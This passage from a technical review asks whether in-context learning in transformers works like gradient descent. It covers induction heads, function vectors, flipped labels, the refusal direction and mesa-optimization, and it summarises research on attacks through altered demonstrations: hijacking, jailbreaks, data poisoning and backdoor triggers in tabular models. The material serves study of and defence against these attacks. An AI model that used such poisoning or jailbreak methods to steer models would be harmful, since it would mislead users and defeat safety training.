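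To show that a model minimises a loss, one must specify the loss in advance and show that the model's computation reliably reduces it. Dherin and colleagues offer some evidence of this. In a transformer trained on regression, the implicit weight changes reduced test error much as fine-tuning did, and pointed in similar directions. They also fitted a single weight change to as many as 100 queries, and it worked well on new ones. Both results again come from regression, where there was already good reason to expect them.

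### Softmax attention as kernel gradient descent

The small-model claim has fared better with softmax attention, though still outside language models. Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, trained a single attention head to classify points on a sphere. Each prompt in their main experiments had 100 labelled points in five classes, with new classes every time. Their theory uses kernel gradient descent, which replaces the dot product between inputs with a similarity function $k$. One step from zero gives the class scores

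$$\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N y_i\,k(x_i, x_q)$$

where $y_i$ is now a vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. Let $k$ be the Gaussian function $\exp(-\lVert x_i - x_q\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)$. For inputs of length 1, this is a constant times $\exp(x_i \cdot x_q/\sigma^2)$, which is the numerator of softmax attention. Dragutinović and colleagues absorb the denominator into the step size and call the result a context-adaptive learning rate.

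Trained softmax layers made almost the same predictions as this formula on each prompt. They also classified better than linear attention, mainly because training could adjust the width $\sigma$ of the similarity function.

Calling this gradient descent slightly overstates the similarity. The step size depends on the query and shrinks when many demonstrations lie near it, whereas ordinary gradient descent fits one function and then applies it to every query. Kernel smoothing describes the procedure at least as well. Some trained layers instead attended to the most distant points and ruled out their labels. Dragutinović and colleagues leave networks with many layers and MLPs to future work.

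### Is a regression loss a goal?

The optimization view matters to AI alignment partly because of the worry about "mesa-optimization", a term Hubinger and colleagues coined in 2019. An optimizer that arises inside a network might have a different objective from the one its developers trained it on, and a capable model could pursue that objective while appearing to serve theirs. If von Oswald and colleagues' hypothesis held for language models, those models would contain optimizers of a kind.

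The regression model has two objectives. Training reduces the error on the query, averaged over many prompts, while the inner procedure reduces the error on the demonstrations in one prompt. Reducing the second error usually reduces the first, but when a demonstration has a false label, the procedure fits that label and the answer to the query gets worse. This is a small but real case of an inner objective diverging from the outer one, and hijacking attacks exploit it.

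A goal in the sense that worries alignment researchers involves much more than minimising an inner loss. The inner loss depends on the data in each prompt, so the network does not pursue any particular outcome from one prompt to the next. The procedure also does not represent the effects of its output, so it cannot choose an output for its consequences. Nothing in it would favour deceiving a developer or resisting further training.

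The procedure also lacks the flexibility that makes goals dangerous. A person who wants to get home will take another road when the usual one is closed. The trained linear layer always takes one step of a fixed size. If larger inputs make it overshoot, the layer has no mechanism for detecting the error or reducing the step size. Deeper stacks take more steps, but their depth fixes the number.

The exact identity cannot fill this gap. If a network had an objective whenever its computation could be rewritten as gradient descent, random networks would have objectives too, and Gemma would acquire a new one with every word of its weather forecast. Deutch and colleagues make the related point that similarity to fine-tuning in their untrained baselines cannot be a sign of learned mesa-optimization, because those networks never learned to learn in context.

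A language model could have goals without running gradient descent on its prompt, because it might represent an outcome and plan towards it by a quite different computation. Doubts about whether models learn from prompts by gradient descent should therefore not reassure us about mesa-optimizers. A proof that a transformer performs linear regression is also little reason for alarm.

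## What has been found inside language models that learn from demonstrations

The tests in the previous section compare a model's behaviour under prompting and fine-tuning, or compare activations across whole layers. Interpretability researchers instead look for the particular attention heads that let a model learn from demonstrations. They test a candidate head by removing its output or by moving that output into another run of the model. These tests do not require assuming a learning algorithm in advance.

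### Induction heads

The best-known of these parts is the induction head, which continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses the sequence A B C A B, after which the model should predict C. Two heads in different layers share the job:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token into the token after it. The vector at C now records that B came before it.
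2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second B produces a query vector that matches the keys of tokens preceded by B. Only C fits, so C gets most of the attention.
3. The induction head copies the identity of C to the current position, which raises the probability of C as the next token.

The procedure works for any tokens, even in sequences that never occurred in training. It normally needs two layers, because a single head compares two tokens without access to what came before either one.

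*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) argued that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, measured by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Early in training, this advantage jumped from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 (a gain of 0.4 nats multiplies the probability of the right token by about 1.5). Induction heads formed over the same short period. One-layer models made the jump only when the researchers modified attention so that one layer could match on the preceding token. In small models without MLPs, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning.

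Olsson and colleagues had no removal experiments for their largest models, and they describe the evidence there as mainly correlational. But in a model with 13 billion weights, they found attention heads that copied repeated random tokens and also made looser matches. One head linked words to their translations. Another, given invented lines built from four templates, put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines with the right template. They compare this matching to nearest-neighbour prediction, which finds the most similar earlier case and repeats its answer.

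### Task vectors and function vectors

Regression can discard the demonstrations once it has fitted a rule, whereas a nearest-neighbour method has to consult them each time it answers. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) tested whether language models also compress demonstrations into something reusable.

Their prompts had the form "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →". To extract a task vector, they ended the prompt with a dummy query, such as "Plum", and saved the activation at the final arrow in a middle layer. They then ran the model on a new query and an arrow, without demonstrations, and replaced the arrow's activation at the same layer with the saved vector. Across 18 simple tasks and models of up to 30 billion weights, this kept 80–90% of the accuracy of ordinary prompting. With neither the vector nor demonstrations, accuracy was only 10–20%.

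The vector could also override demonstrations. When LLaMA's prompt showed verbs changing from present to past tense but the injected vector came from a task that adds "-ing", the model added "-ing" 95% of the time.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced similar information to individual heads. They recorded each head's average output on prompts for a task, then shuffled the labels in those prompts so that the demonstrations no longer showed the task. They replaced one head's output at a time with its recorded average and measured how much this helped the model give the right answer. Of GPT-J's 448 heads, they kept the ten that helped most and called the sum of their average outputs the function vector.

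Adding this vector about a third of the way up the network raised average accuracy without demonstrations over six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J, and from 8.2% to 83.8% in Llama 2 with 70 billion weights. These figures count only queries that the model got right with ten demonstrations. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. However, *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) could not get function vectors to induce tasks without demonstrations in Gemma 3.

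One-step regression has the same two-part structure. It fits a vector using only the demonstrations, then applies that vector to any query. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector, like this fitted vector, is a linear combination of the demonstrations.

But a fitted rule contains only what the demonstrations supply. In one of the tasks, naming a country's capital, a rule fitted to the capitals of France, Japan and Peru cannot produce the capital of Kenya. The model must already have that fact stored, and the vector indicates which knowledge to use. Todd and colleagues therefore compare a function vector to a reference in a computer program, which triggers a procedure stored elsewhere.

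### Which heads matter

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. Some heads score highly on both measures, so Yin and Steinhardt spared the top 2% of function-vector heads when removing induction heads, and vice versa. In models above a billion weights, removing induction heads then reduced accuracy on ten-demonstration prompts by about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy much more.

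Induction heads mattered more in all but the smallest models when in-context learning was measured as Olsson and colleagues measured it, by how much better a model predicts late tokens than early ones. Much of the apparent disagreement therefore comes from using "in-context learning" for both predicting the end of a long text, which depends heavily on repetition, and following demonstrations, which depends on working out the task.

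In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many of the function-vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier in training.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) confirmed that function-vector heads matter more than induction heads for accuracy with demonstrations. But it also found that models with looped layers, or with layers added during training, relied more on induction heads than a standard model did.

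*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) found that some of the heads that respond to demonstrations make the right answer less likely. Removing these "cancellers" from three small Pythia models improved accuracy on rule-learning tasks by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. In one case, removing the supporting heads lowered the log-odds of the right answer by 0.25 nats, removing the cancellers raised them by 0.29, and removing both changed almost nothing. A group of heads can therefore matter a lot even if removing them all has little net effect, which is a reason for caution about Yin and Steinhardt's result for induction heads.

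### A circuit for labelling sentences

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) traced a whole computation in three models with three to four billion weights. The prompts labelled sentences with invented words, such as "foo" for pleasant events and "bar" for unpleasant ones, so the models could not have learned the labels' meanings in training.

About twenty attention heads in the middle layers write the class of each sentence into the label that follows it. At the query, about ninety heads in upper layers compare the new sentence's class with the stored classes and copy the labels that match. Gao and Gao describe these reader heads as "in effect, induction heads keyed on a class". About two dozen other heads suppress the most recent label. Without them, the model's preference for the right answer nearly triples on average, but the model becomes biased towards whichever label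 came last.

To check the account, Gao and Gao used pairs of prompts that differed in one detail and moved activations between them. When they swapped the two labels throughout, the value vectors at the label tokens carried the effect. When they replaced a sentence with one of the other class, the key vectors carried it. Replacing a sentence with another of the same class and length barely changed the answer, so the circuit uses only the sentence's class.

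Yin and Steinhardt identified induction heads by how they respond to repeated random tokens. A head that matches by class might perform the same kind of lookup but do poorly on that test. Todd and colleagues' function-vector heads also attend mainly to the demonstrations' answers. The boundary between the two kinds of head may therefore depend as much on the tests as on the model.

### Random and flipped labels

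Making every label false by reversing its sign also reverses the sign of a regression learner's one-step answer, so 2.25 in the worked example becomes −2.25. If a random share $p$ of the labels is reversed, the expected answer is $(1-2p)$ times the original, which is zero when $p$ is one half. On a task with two classes, accuracy should therefore fall to chance when half the labels are reversed. When all are reversed, a learner that was right 90% of the time should be right 10% of the time.

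In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave six language models, the largest of them GPT-3, prompts with 16 demonstrations and replaced each label with one chosen at random from the set of possible labels. Performance fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points, averaging 2.6 in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. The demonstrations still helped because they showed the format, the kind of text and the possible answers.

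*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) shows that the labels in the demonstrations strongly affect a model's answers. When all eight demonstrations had the same label, six base models got at most 12% of the items from the other class right. When the labels were assorted nonsense words, the models put 42–67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on the correct word. Both results are consistent with regression, because a constant rule fits identical labels perfectly and a weighted sum of labels contains only labels from the prompt.

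Min and colleagues' result was less general than it seemed. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) measured the probability of the right label as well as accuracy, and used as many demonstrations as would fit in the prompt. When a model given true labels did better than guessing, switching to random labels nearly always lowered that probability. The effect grew with longer prompts and larger models. LLaMA-2 also learned from demonstrations to tell which of two of the paper's authors had written a private message, which it could not have known from training.

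Flipped labels are a harder test, because they contradict what the model learned in training. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei et al., 2023) used 16 demonstrations per class. When every label was flipped, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002, scored against the true labels, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Reversing every answer would have given 9.7%. The accuracy of Google's PaLM models fell to as low as 31%, while small models hardly changed their answers. Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM fine-tuned to follow instructions, never scored clearly below chance.

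Unlike older small models, newer ones change their answers when the labels in the demonstrations are flipped, but they don't reliably reverse them. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct eight demonstrations of the sentiment task SST-2. Its accuracy was 92.5% with true labels and 47.4% with flipped ones, so the flipped demonstrations disrupted its original labelling without teaching it the reversed rule. More demonstrations may be needed. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) found that a model needed substantially more demonstrations to flip sentiment labels than to adopt a persona.

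Fine-tuning also affects how easily a prompt can override prior knowledge. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) trained models on tasks whose labels were arbitrary symbols. This restored much of the models' ability to follow flipped labels, which instruction tuning had reduced.

These results rule out a regression learner that starts from zero, but a language model has prior knowledge. Suppose gradient descent starts from a vector $v_0$ that represents it, and the demonstrations follow a rule $w$. With very many demonstrations, and inputs that vary equally in all directions with variance 1, $L$ steps of size $\eta$ give

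$$v_L = w + (1-\eta)^L\,(v_0 - w)$$

If the demonstrations reverse the prior, so that $w = -v_0$, one step gives $(1-2\eta)v_0$. With the step size of 4/7 from the earlier example, the answer changes sign but is only a seventh as strong as before. With a step size below one half, one step never changes the sign, however long the prompt. Five steps at 4/7 remove nearly all of the prior's influence.

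Kossen and colleagues found that performance on flipped labels levelled off before the models fully adopted the new rule. This plateau is compatible with one or two small gradient steps, but it counts against the idea that language models run an optimizer nearly to convergence, even though they have dozens of layers in which to do so.

### The same computation at another level?

The induction-head and gradient-descent explanations of in-context learning could both be true, because one describes which parts of the model move which information and the other describes what the model computes as a result.

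In Gao and Gao's circuit, the reader heads weight each label by how well its sentence matches the query, then add up the results. Dragutinović and colleagues' kernel formula does the same. Both the circuit and the formula can be described as a lookup or as one step of regression on features that the model learned in training, and for the circuit these two descriptions largely coincide.

The circuit differs from gradient descent at the second step. Another gradient step would need what is left of each label after the first step's prediction is subtracted, and none of the components that Gao and Gao name computes this. The readers also make little use of the labels unless some label has occurred at least twice, whereas a gradient step would use the labels of similar sentences even without a repeat.

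The findings are therefore compatible with a modest version of the small-model claim, in which a language model makes one similarity-weighted vote over its demonstrations, but they don't support the stronger version, in which successive layers reduce an error. Olsson and colleagues also reported no evidence of mesa-optimizers. However, the circuit covers only short prompts with simple labels, so models could use other methods for other tasks. Attention may not be necessary, since *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that state-space models, which process text without attention, could also learn tasks with flipped labels.

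The choice of description matters for safety because it changes how much influence one demonstration can have. In the linear layer, a single altered label can move the answer without limit. In a softmax lookup, the weights add up to at most one, so a single demonstration can dominate a head's attention but cannot add more than its own value. Predictions about attacks that depend on unlimited influence may therefore not carry over from the linear layer to the softmax lookup.

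### Correlated demonstrations

The regression theorems assume that demonstrations are independent, whereas neighbouring passages of real text tend to be alike. Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, worked out the effect of this for linear attention. If the inputs are correlated with one another but not with the query, $N$ demonstrations are worth only

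$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1+\rho}{k_2+\rho}\,N$$

independent ones. Here $\rho$ is the variance of the noise in the labels. To get $k_2$, take each demonstration, add up its squared correlations with every demonstration in the prompt (including itself), and average the totals. For independent demonstrations $k_2$ is 1 and nothing is lost. If $k_2$ is 4 and there is no noise, 100 demonstrations do the work of 25.

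A query correlated with the demonstrations before it instead lowers the error. The reduction was modest for linear attention and much larger for softmax attention, which can concentrate on the most informative tokens for each query. This weakens the case for treating linear attention as a substitute for softmax, because that case relied on independent inputs.

A long prompt full of similar harmful exchanges, followed by another request of the same kind, would have both sorts of correlation, so the number of demonstrations alone may be a poor guide to how strongly they influence the model. However, Letey and colleagues tested regression transformers rather than language models, and their formula assumes that correlations fade over a distance that is short compared with the length of the prompt.

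### Where refusal sits

None of these circuits explains why a chat model declines a request. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues (2024) compared average activations on harmful and harmless instructions in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights. In each model, they found a direction in activation space that largely controlled refusal. Erasing it made the models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Adversarial suffixes also suppressed activation along this direction.

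Later findings are more complex. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger et al., 2025) found several independent directions that affect refusal, as well as multidimensional regions. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao et al., 2025) distinguished a model's representation of whether a request is harmful from the signal that makes it refuse. Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal while the model still represented the request as harmful.

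Treating refusal as the regression model's starting point $v_0$, a prior that harmful demonstrations gradually replace, cannot account for a language model that still represents a request as harmful but answers it anyway. This is because $v_0$ is a single vector, and fitting the demonstrations overwrites it.

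## Controlling the output by altering one demonstration

A theorem by Anwar and colleagues is the most direct link between the regression model and attacks on prompts. It applies to the single linear layer that Zhang and colleagues analysed, trained by gradient flow on clean prompts. An attacker who knows the layer's weights and the whole prompt can make the layer output any number by replacing any one demonstration. This holds throughout training and in the limit of infinite training time.

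The attacker needs to change only one part of the demonstration. They can keep an ordinary input and choose its label, or keep any nonzero label and choose the input.

### Why one demonstration is enough

For a prompt with $M$ demonstrations, the layer's answer is

$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^M y_i\, s_i, \qquad s_i = x_i^\top W x_q$$

where $W$ combines the trained weights and, once training is complete, is the preconditioner $\Gamma^{-1}$. The proof relies on results by Zhang and colleagues, who showed that $W$ never becomes zero and that the weights that would add further terms to the formula stay at zero throughout training.

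Changing the label of demonstration $j$ from $y_j$ to $y_{\text{adv}}$ moves the answer by $(y_{\text{adv}} - y_j)s_j/M$. To reach $y_{\text{bad}}$, the attacker therefore needs

$$y_{\text{adv}} = y_j + \frac{M\,(y_{\text{bad}} - \hat{y})}{s_j}$$

This fails only if $s_j$ is exactly zero, which has probability zero when the inputs are Gaussian.

In the worked example with step size 4/3, the answer is 3, and each $s_i$ is 4/3 times the score in the table. To get −10 instead, an attacker has to change the answer by −13. The fourth demonstration has a score of 1, so its label must change by $4 \cdot (-13)/(4/3) = -39$, from 3 to −36. The third has more influence because its score is 3, so changing its label from 1 to −12 is enough. The attacker could also leave the fourth label at 3 and replace its input $(1,-1)$ with $(-4.8, -2.4)$, which points directly away from the query.

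Statisticians have long known about this weakness. According to *Robust Linear Regression for General Feature Distribution* (2022), standard regression methods might break down because of one contaminated data point. Anwar and colleagues make the same point about least squares, whose prediction is also a weighted sum of the labels. The weakness comes from the algorithm, so any other network that took one gradient step would share it. The theorem is relevant to language models only to the extent that they combine demonstrations in a similar way.

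### When the labels are words

The formula for $y_{\text{adv}}$ contains a factor of $M$ because each demonstration contributes only $1/M$ of the average. If the prompt repeats the worked example's four demonstrations 25 times, the answer is still 3, but an attacker who changes one copy of the fourth demonstration must set its label to −972. If the attacker can change all 25 copies, −36 is enough again. The size of the required change depends on the proportion of demonstrations the attacker controls.

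Labels written in words cannot take such extreme values. A demonstration can label a review "negative", but not 300 times as negative as usual. Suppose the labels in the worked example had to lie between −3 and 3. Changing the fourth label to −3 would move the answer from 3 to 1, and changing all four would bring it only to −7. With a limit on both labels and scores, the influence of one demonstration shrinks in proportion to $1/M$, so in a long prompt the attacker has to alter a substantial share of the demonstrations.

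In modular arithmetic, the labels are limited to a fixed set of whole numbers. In *Learning to grok* (2024), one false label did not change a small transformer's accuracy on longer prompts. The model was highly robust even when about 40% of the labels were false, but a shallower model was not. These labels were corrupted at random, however, and an attacker would choose them more carefully.

With softmax attention, one demonstration can dominate a head's attention, so an attacker who controls the text of a demonstration's input might also control the answer without using an extreme label. This suggests that a few altered inputs may do a lot of damage in language models, while an attacker who can only change labels would probably need to falsify many of them.

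### Attacks on GPT-2-style regression models

The theorem does not cover transformers with softmax and many layers, so Anwar and colleagues tested attacks on them experimentally. They trained GPT-2-style models, most with eight layers, on prompts with 40 demonstrations in 20 dimensions. For each attack, they set the chosen inputs or labels to zero, then adjusted them over 100 steps of gradient descent to bring the model's output as close as possible to the answer that an unrelated weight vector would give.

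One altered input was enough to bring the output very close to the target. With labels, they generally had to alter several.

In the linear layer, changing an input is a more effective attack than changing a label. With 40 demonstrations in 20 dimensions, the size of a typical label and the length of a typical input are both about 4.5. To move the answer by 6, an attacker has to change one typical label by about 80, or 18 times its usual size. An attacker who changes an input instead can point it along the query, which random inputs in 20 dimensions hardly ever do, and then needs to make it only about four times as long as usual.

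Some of the difference may also come from a weak search. When Anwar and colleagues ran a similar search against least squares, altering a single label again worked much worse than altering a single input, even though one altered label is always enough in principle to control the output of least squares. The search therefore missed attacks that exist, and it may have missed successful attacks on the transformers too.

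They also varied the length of the prompt, training a separate model for each length. Longer prompts made the models more robust when the number of altered demonstrations was fixed, but hardly changed robustness when the *proportion* was fixed. The factor of $M$ predicts this pattern, but any procedure that roughly averages its demonstrations would produce it. Adding layers did not consistently help.

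### Training on three altered demonstrations

For adversarial training, Anwar and colleagues ran a new attack on the model at each training step, altering one or three demonstrations. To save time, they ran each attack for only five gradient steps during training, compared with 100 in the tests.

Models trained on three altered demonstrations resisted attacks on seven, especially when the training had altered inputs. Adversarial training for all 500,000 steps worked about as well as 100,000 additional adversarial steps after ordinary training. Training on altered labels improved robustness to altered inputs only modestly, and the same was true in reverse. Training on altered inputs helped a great deal against attacks that changed input and label together, but 20 of the 21 numbers in such an attack belong to the input.

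Training on altered inputs reduced accuracy on clean prompts very slightly, and training on altered labels reduced it moderately. Anwar and colleagues call the overall success surprising, because statisticians took a long time to design efficient regression methods that withstand such attacks. They also warn that linear regression is a simple task.

The single-layer theory cannot explain this success. When the answer is a weighted sum of the labels, an attacker can force any output by changing one label, whatever examples the layer was trained on. To resist the attack, a model has to detect the suspicious demonstration and give it less weight. Softmax attention and MLPs make that possible, but the experiments do not show how the trained models do it.

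A stronger search might break them. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, notes that stronger attacks have defeated many defences that looked effective at first, but that adversarial training is among the most reliable.

### Do attacks transfer between algorithms?

An attack can also help identify the algorithm a model runs. If two procedures always give the same answer, an attack built for one must work on the other. If the attack fails on the other, the procedures differ, even if they agree on ordinary prompts. Rescaled inputs can reveal such differences too.

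The table compares three procedures on the worked example's original prompt and on an altered version in which the attacker sets the fourth input to $(-4.8, -2.4)$ to make one gradient step return −10.

| Procedure | Original prompt | Altered prompt |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step of size 4/3 | 3 | −10 |
| Two gradient steps of size 4/3 | 3 | 85.5 |
| Least squares | 3 | −0.9 |

All three procedures agree on the original prompt. Altering the prompt makes all three answers wrong, but only the procedure the attack was designed for outputs the attack's target value.

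Anwar and colleagues found the same pattern in trained models. They used the theorem's formulas to build attacks on one gradient step. These attacks steered the output of a trained linear layer almost exactly to the target. In the GPT-2-style models, they caused large errors at every depth tested but did not bring the outputs near the target.

Least squares and the transformers were compared on the same attacked prompts. When the attack altered inputs and was designed for least squares, some transformers gave predictions similar to those of least squares and others did not. When the attack was designed for a transformer, the predictions differed much more, and the gap widened as the target moved away from the true answer. The transformers therefore appear to have weaknesses that least squares lacks.

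Attacks transferred easily between three-layer or six-layer transformers that differed only in the random seed used for training, but less and less well between larger ones. All these models had similar accuracy on ordinary prompts.

This counts against the simplest form of the optimization view, in which training leads a transformer to one known algorithm. If every large model ran least squares or the same sequence of gradient steps, an attack on one should work on the rest. The view may still describe the models' answers on ordinary prompts, but it does not predict how they respond to attacks, which safety researchers need to know.

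The tests are weaker evidence against more flexible versions of the view. Garg and colleagues had already shown that a deep transformer does far better than one gradient step, so one-step attacks could be expected to fail. The mismatch with least squares does not rule out several gradient steps either. In the table, the second step overshoots by a wide margin because a step size that suits the original inputs is far too large for the altered one. Attacks could also fail to transfer between two models that both run gradient descent, if the models use different numbers of steps or different step sizes.

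Anwar and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They describe their analysis as non-mechanistic because it compares the models' outputs without examining their internal computation. They cannot tell whether their models run different algorithms or the same algorithm with different settings.

### Altered demonstrations in language models

In *Hijacking Large Language Models via Adversarial In-Context Learning*, Zhou, Qiang and colleagues (2023) carried out this kind of targeted attack on language models. They used the model's gradients to find a few tokens to add to each demonstration's input so that the model would call every film review positive. They kept all the labels correct.

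With eight demonstrations, the four models tested classified at most 0.8% of negative reviews correctly, compared with 81–93% before the attack. LLaMA-3.1-8B classified 73.4% of negative SST-2 reviews correctly with two altered demonstrations, 8.2% with four and none with eight. The proportion of altered demonstrations was 100% each time, so the regression experiments suggest that accuracy should change little with length. The longer prompts gave the search more tokens to adjust, which may explain the difference. The older model OPT-6.7B got every negative SST-2 review wrong with only two demonstrations.

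The same method worked as a jailbreak. With four demonstrations of harmful answers, LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 1.5% of harmful requests, and adding the tokens raised this to 62%. However, Zhou and colleagues counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success, which probably overstates the harm. They think the attack works because the added tokens draw the model's attention away from the relevant context. If so, it works through softmax attention and does not depend on the theorem's unlimited labels.

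He, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning*, aimed only to lower accuracy, not to produce a particular output. They changed up to five words, characters or tokens in each demonstration's input and again kept the labels. They relied on Hendel and colleagues' finding that a middle-layer activation summarises the task, rather than on a regression theory, and chose the changes that distorted such activations most.

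This table gives the accuracy of Llama-2-7B on three of their tasks, with five demonstrations per prompt.

| Task | Clean | Random labels | Synonyms in inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment, 2 classes) | 88.6% | 82.1% | 18.5% |
| Emo (emotion, 4 classes) | 73.1% | 43.6% | 11.9% |
| AG (news topic, 4 classes) | 73.2% | 57.0% | 13.6% |

Altered inputs did far more damage than random labels, as in the regression experiments. The comparison is not quite fair, because the researchers searched for harmful synonyms but drew the labels at random. An accuracy of 18.5% on a two-class task is well below chance, so the model must often have chosen the wrong class systematically or given no valid label. On SST-2, random labels did little harm, as in the tests by Min and colleagues.

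Some of the damage depended on the exact wording. When GPT-4 paraphrased the altered SST-2 demonstrations, accuracy recovered to 80.2% for inputs with added tokens, but only to 52.1% for inputs with synonyms. The regression model has no equivalent of rewriting an input while keeping its meaning.

The changes to demonstrations that He and colleagues found using Llama-2-7B also made other models less accurate. Open models lost over 30% of their accuracy, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 lost about 10%. This is consistent with the poor transfer between large regression models, because it is easier to make another model give a wrong output than to make it give a particular wrong output. The attacks built for one gradient step also made GPT-2-style models give wrong outputs.

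### Attacks on models for tables

Tabular foundation models lie between the regression model and language models. They are pretrained networks that take labelled rows of a table as context and predict the labels of new rows without changing their weights. Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, tested two of them, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, on recognising malicious network traffic from 2,000 labelled rows.

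A backdoor attack sets selected features in some rows to a conspicuous value, called a trigger, and labels those rows harmless. It then puts the trigger into malicious queries. On one dataset, ten altered rows were enough to make TabPFN-2.5 classify 96% of these queries as harmless, and TabICL 99.7%. Accuracy on queries without the trigger stayed very high.

False labels alone had much less effect. After flipping the labels of a tenth of the malicious rows, both models still classified over 99% of queries correctly. With a fifth flipped, TabPFN-2.5 classified 98.9% correctly and TabICL 88.2%.

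A similarity-weighted vote explains the backdoor well. The trigger sets one or more features to ten standard deviations, so each of these features adds 100 to the dot product when both the row and the query contain the trigger. An ordinary feature adds about 1. The ten altered rows therefore outweigh a great many others, but only when the query contains the trigger. Unlike the attacker in the theorem, this attacker must also alter the query.

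Models of this type are not especially fragile in general. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested several attacks that use no trigger on 49 classification datasets. One of them, hub poison, corrupted the context and lowered TabPFN's mean accuracy from 85.4% to 82.8%. XGBoost, a conventional decision-tree method, dropped from 82.8% to 78.2%.

### How many demonstrations must change

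In language models, damage often grows with the share of altered demonstrations. He et al. altered part of the pool from which they drew demonstrations for SST-2. Accuracy fell by over 7% when they altered a tenth of the pool and by 15% when they altered a fifth. Altering the whole pool with synonyms lowered accuracy by 70 percentage points, so the damage was roughly proportional to the share altered, as a weighted average would suggest. However, when they altered a tenth of the pool, most prompts contained no altered demonstration, and the accuracy figures combine these prompts with those that did.

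Studies of backdoors in language models have found different effects from adding poisoned demonstrations. In *Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks* (2024), a language model wrote programs for a visual reasoning task from eight demonstrations. Raising the number of poisoned demonstrations from one to eight made the backdoor work more often, but the model also began to write malicious programs when no trigger was present. In *Instruction Backdoor Attacks Against Customized LLMs* (2024), the prompt already contained an instruction that created the backdoor, and adding poisoned demonstrations made the attack less effective. The regression model does not include instructions, so it cannot predict what happens in that case.

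Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, tested whether compliance depends on the number of harmful demonstrations or on their proportion. They kept the number at 8, 16 or 32 and added harmless requests with helpful answers. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-31B then complied with fewer harmful requests, so the proportion mattered for them. OLMo-3.1-32B showed no significant change, so only the number seemed to matter for it. GPT-OSS-20B rarely complied, whatever the mixture.

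The theory is consistent with either result, which makes it less informative. In linear attention, a demonstration on an unrelated subject has a score near zero but still increases $M$, so it dilutes the harmful demonstrations. A softmax head can give the unrelated demonstration almost no weight, so the harmful ones keep their influence. Dai and Patel could not have predicted from the regression results which model would behave in which way.

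The position of demonstrations also matters, although it makes no difference to a single linear layer. As a defence, Zhou and colleagues added a few clean demonstrations either before or after the four altered ones in a prompt, keeping the proportion of clean demonstrations the same in both cases. For Vicuna-7B on one set of film reviews, placing them before the altered demonstrations raised accuracy on negative reviews from 6.7% to 70.4%, while placing them after had no benefit. For the jailbreak of LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, placing them before did not help, but placing them after cut the attack success rate from 62% to 9.3%.

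### Does adversarial training carry over?

None of these studies tested whether a language model trained on a few altered demonstrations would resist more of them. Zhou and colleagues ruled out retraining as too expensive and tested only defences that change the prompt. The other studies either tested no defences or also tested only changes to the prompt.

*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, 2025) suggests that a model can learn some robustness to altered queries from its demonstrations. Djilani used adversarial training inside the prompt, gradually replacing the rows in the context with attacked ones. This made tabular models more robust to attacks on new rows without changing any weights.

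Kumano proved a stronger result for linear transformers that classify points from two Gaussian clouds. The attacker can move the query a limited distance, and the demonstrations are clean. A deep enough transformer, trained on attacked queries from many tasks, approaches the best possible robust accuracy on new tasks as the number of demonstrations grows. Ordinary training cannot achieve this, even with unlimited data.

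The mathematics shows what the adversarial training changes. If $\mu$ is the mean that separates the clouds and $\Sigma$ their covariance, the best classifier for clean queries uses the direction $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, which relies heavily on features that vary little. The best robust classifier uses

$$(\Sigma + \tau I)^{-1}\mu$$

where $\tau$ grows with the distance the attacker may move the query. Adding $\tau$ to every variance reduces the reliance on those features, since a small change to one of them could otherwise flip the answer. The classifier may lose accuracy on clean queries as a result, and it needs more demonstrations.

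This gives a reason to expect robustness to extend to new tasks, but the proof assumes a limit on the attacker's changes and unaltered demonstrations, so it does not explain why models trained on three altered demonstrations resisted attacks that altered seven. The nearest equivalent for language models is to train on short adversarial suffixes and attack with longer ones. These attacks add tokens to a request and do not involve demonstrations.

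## Training on short adversarial suffixes to resist long ones

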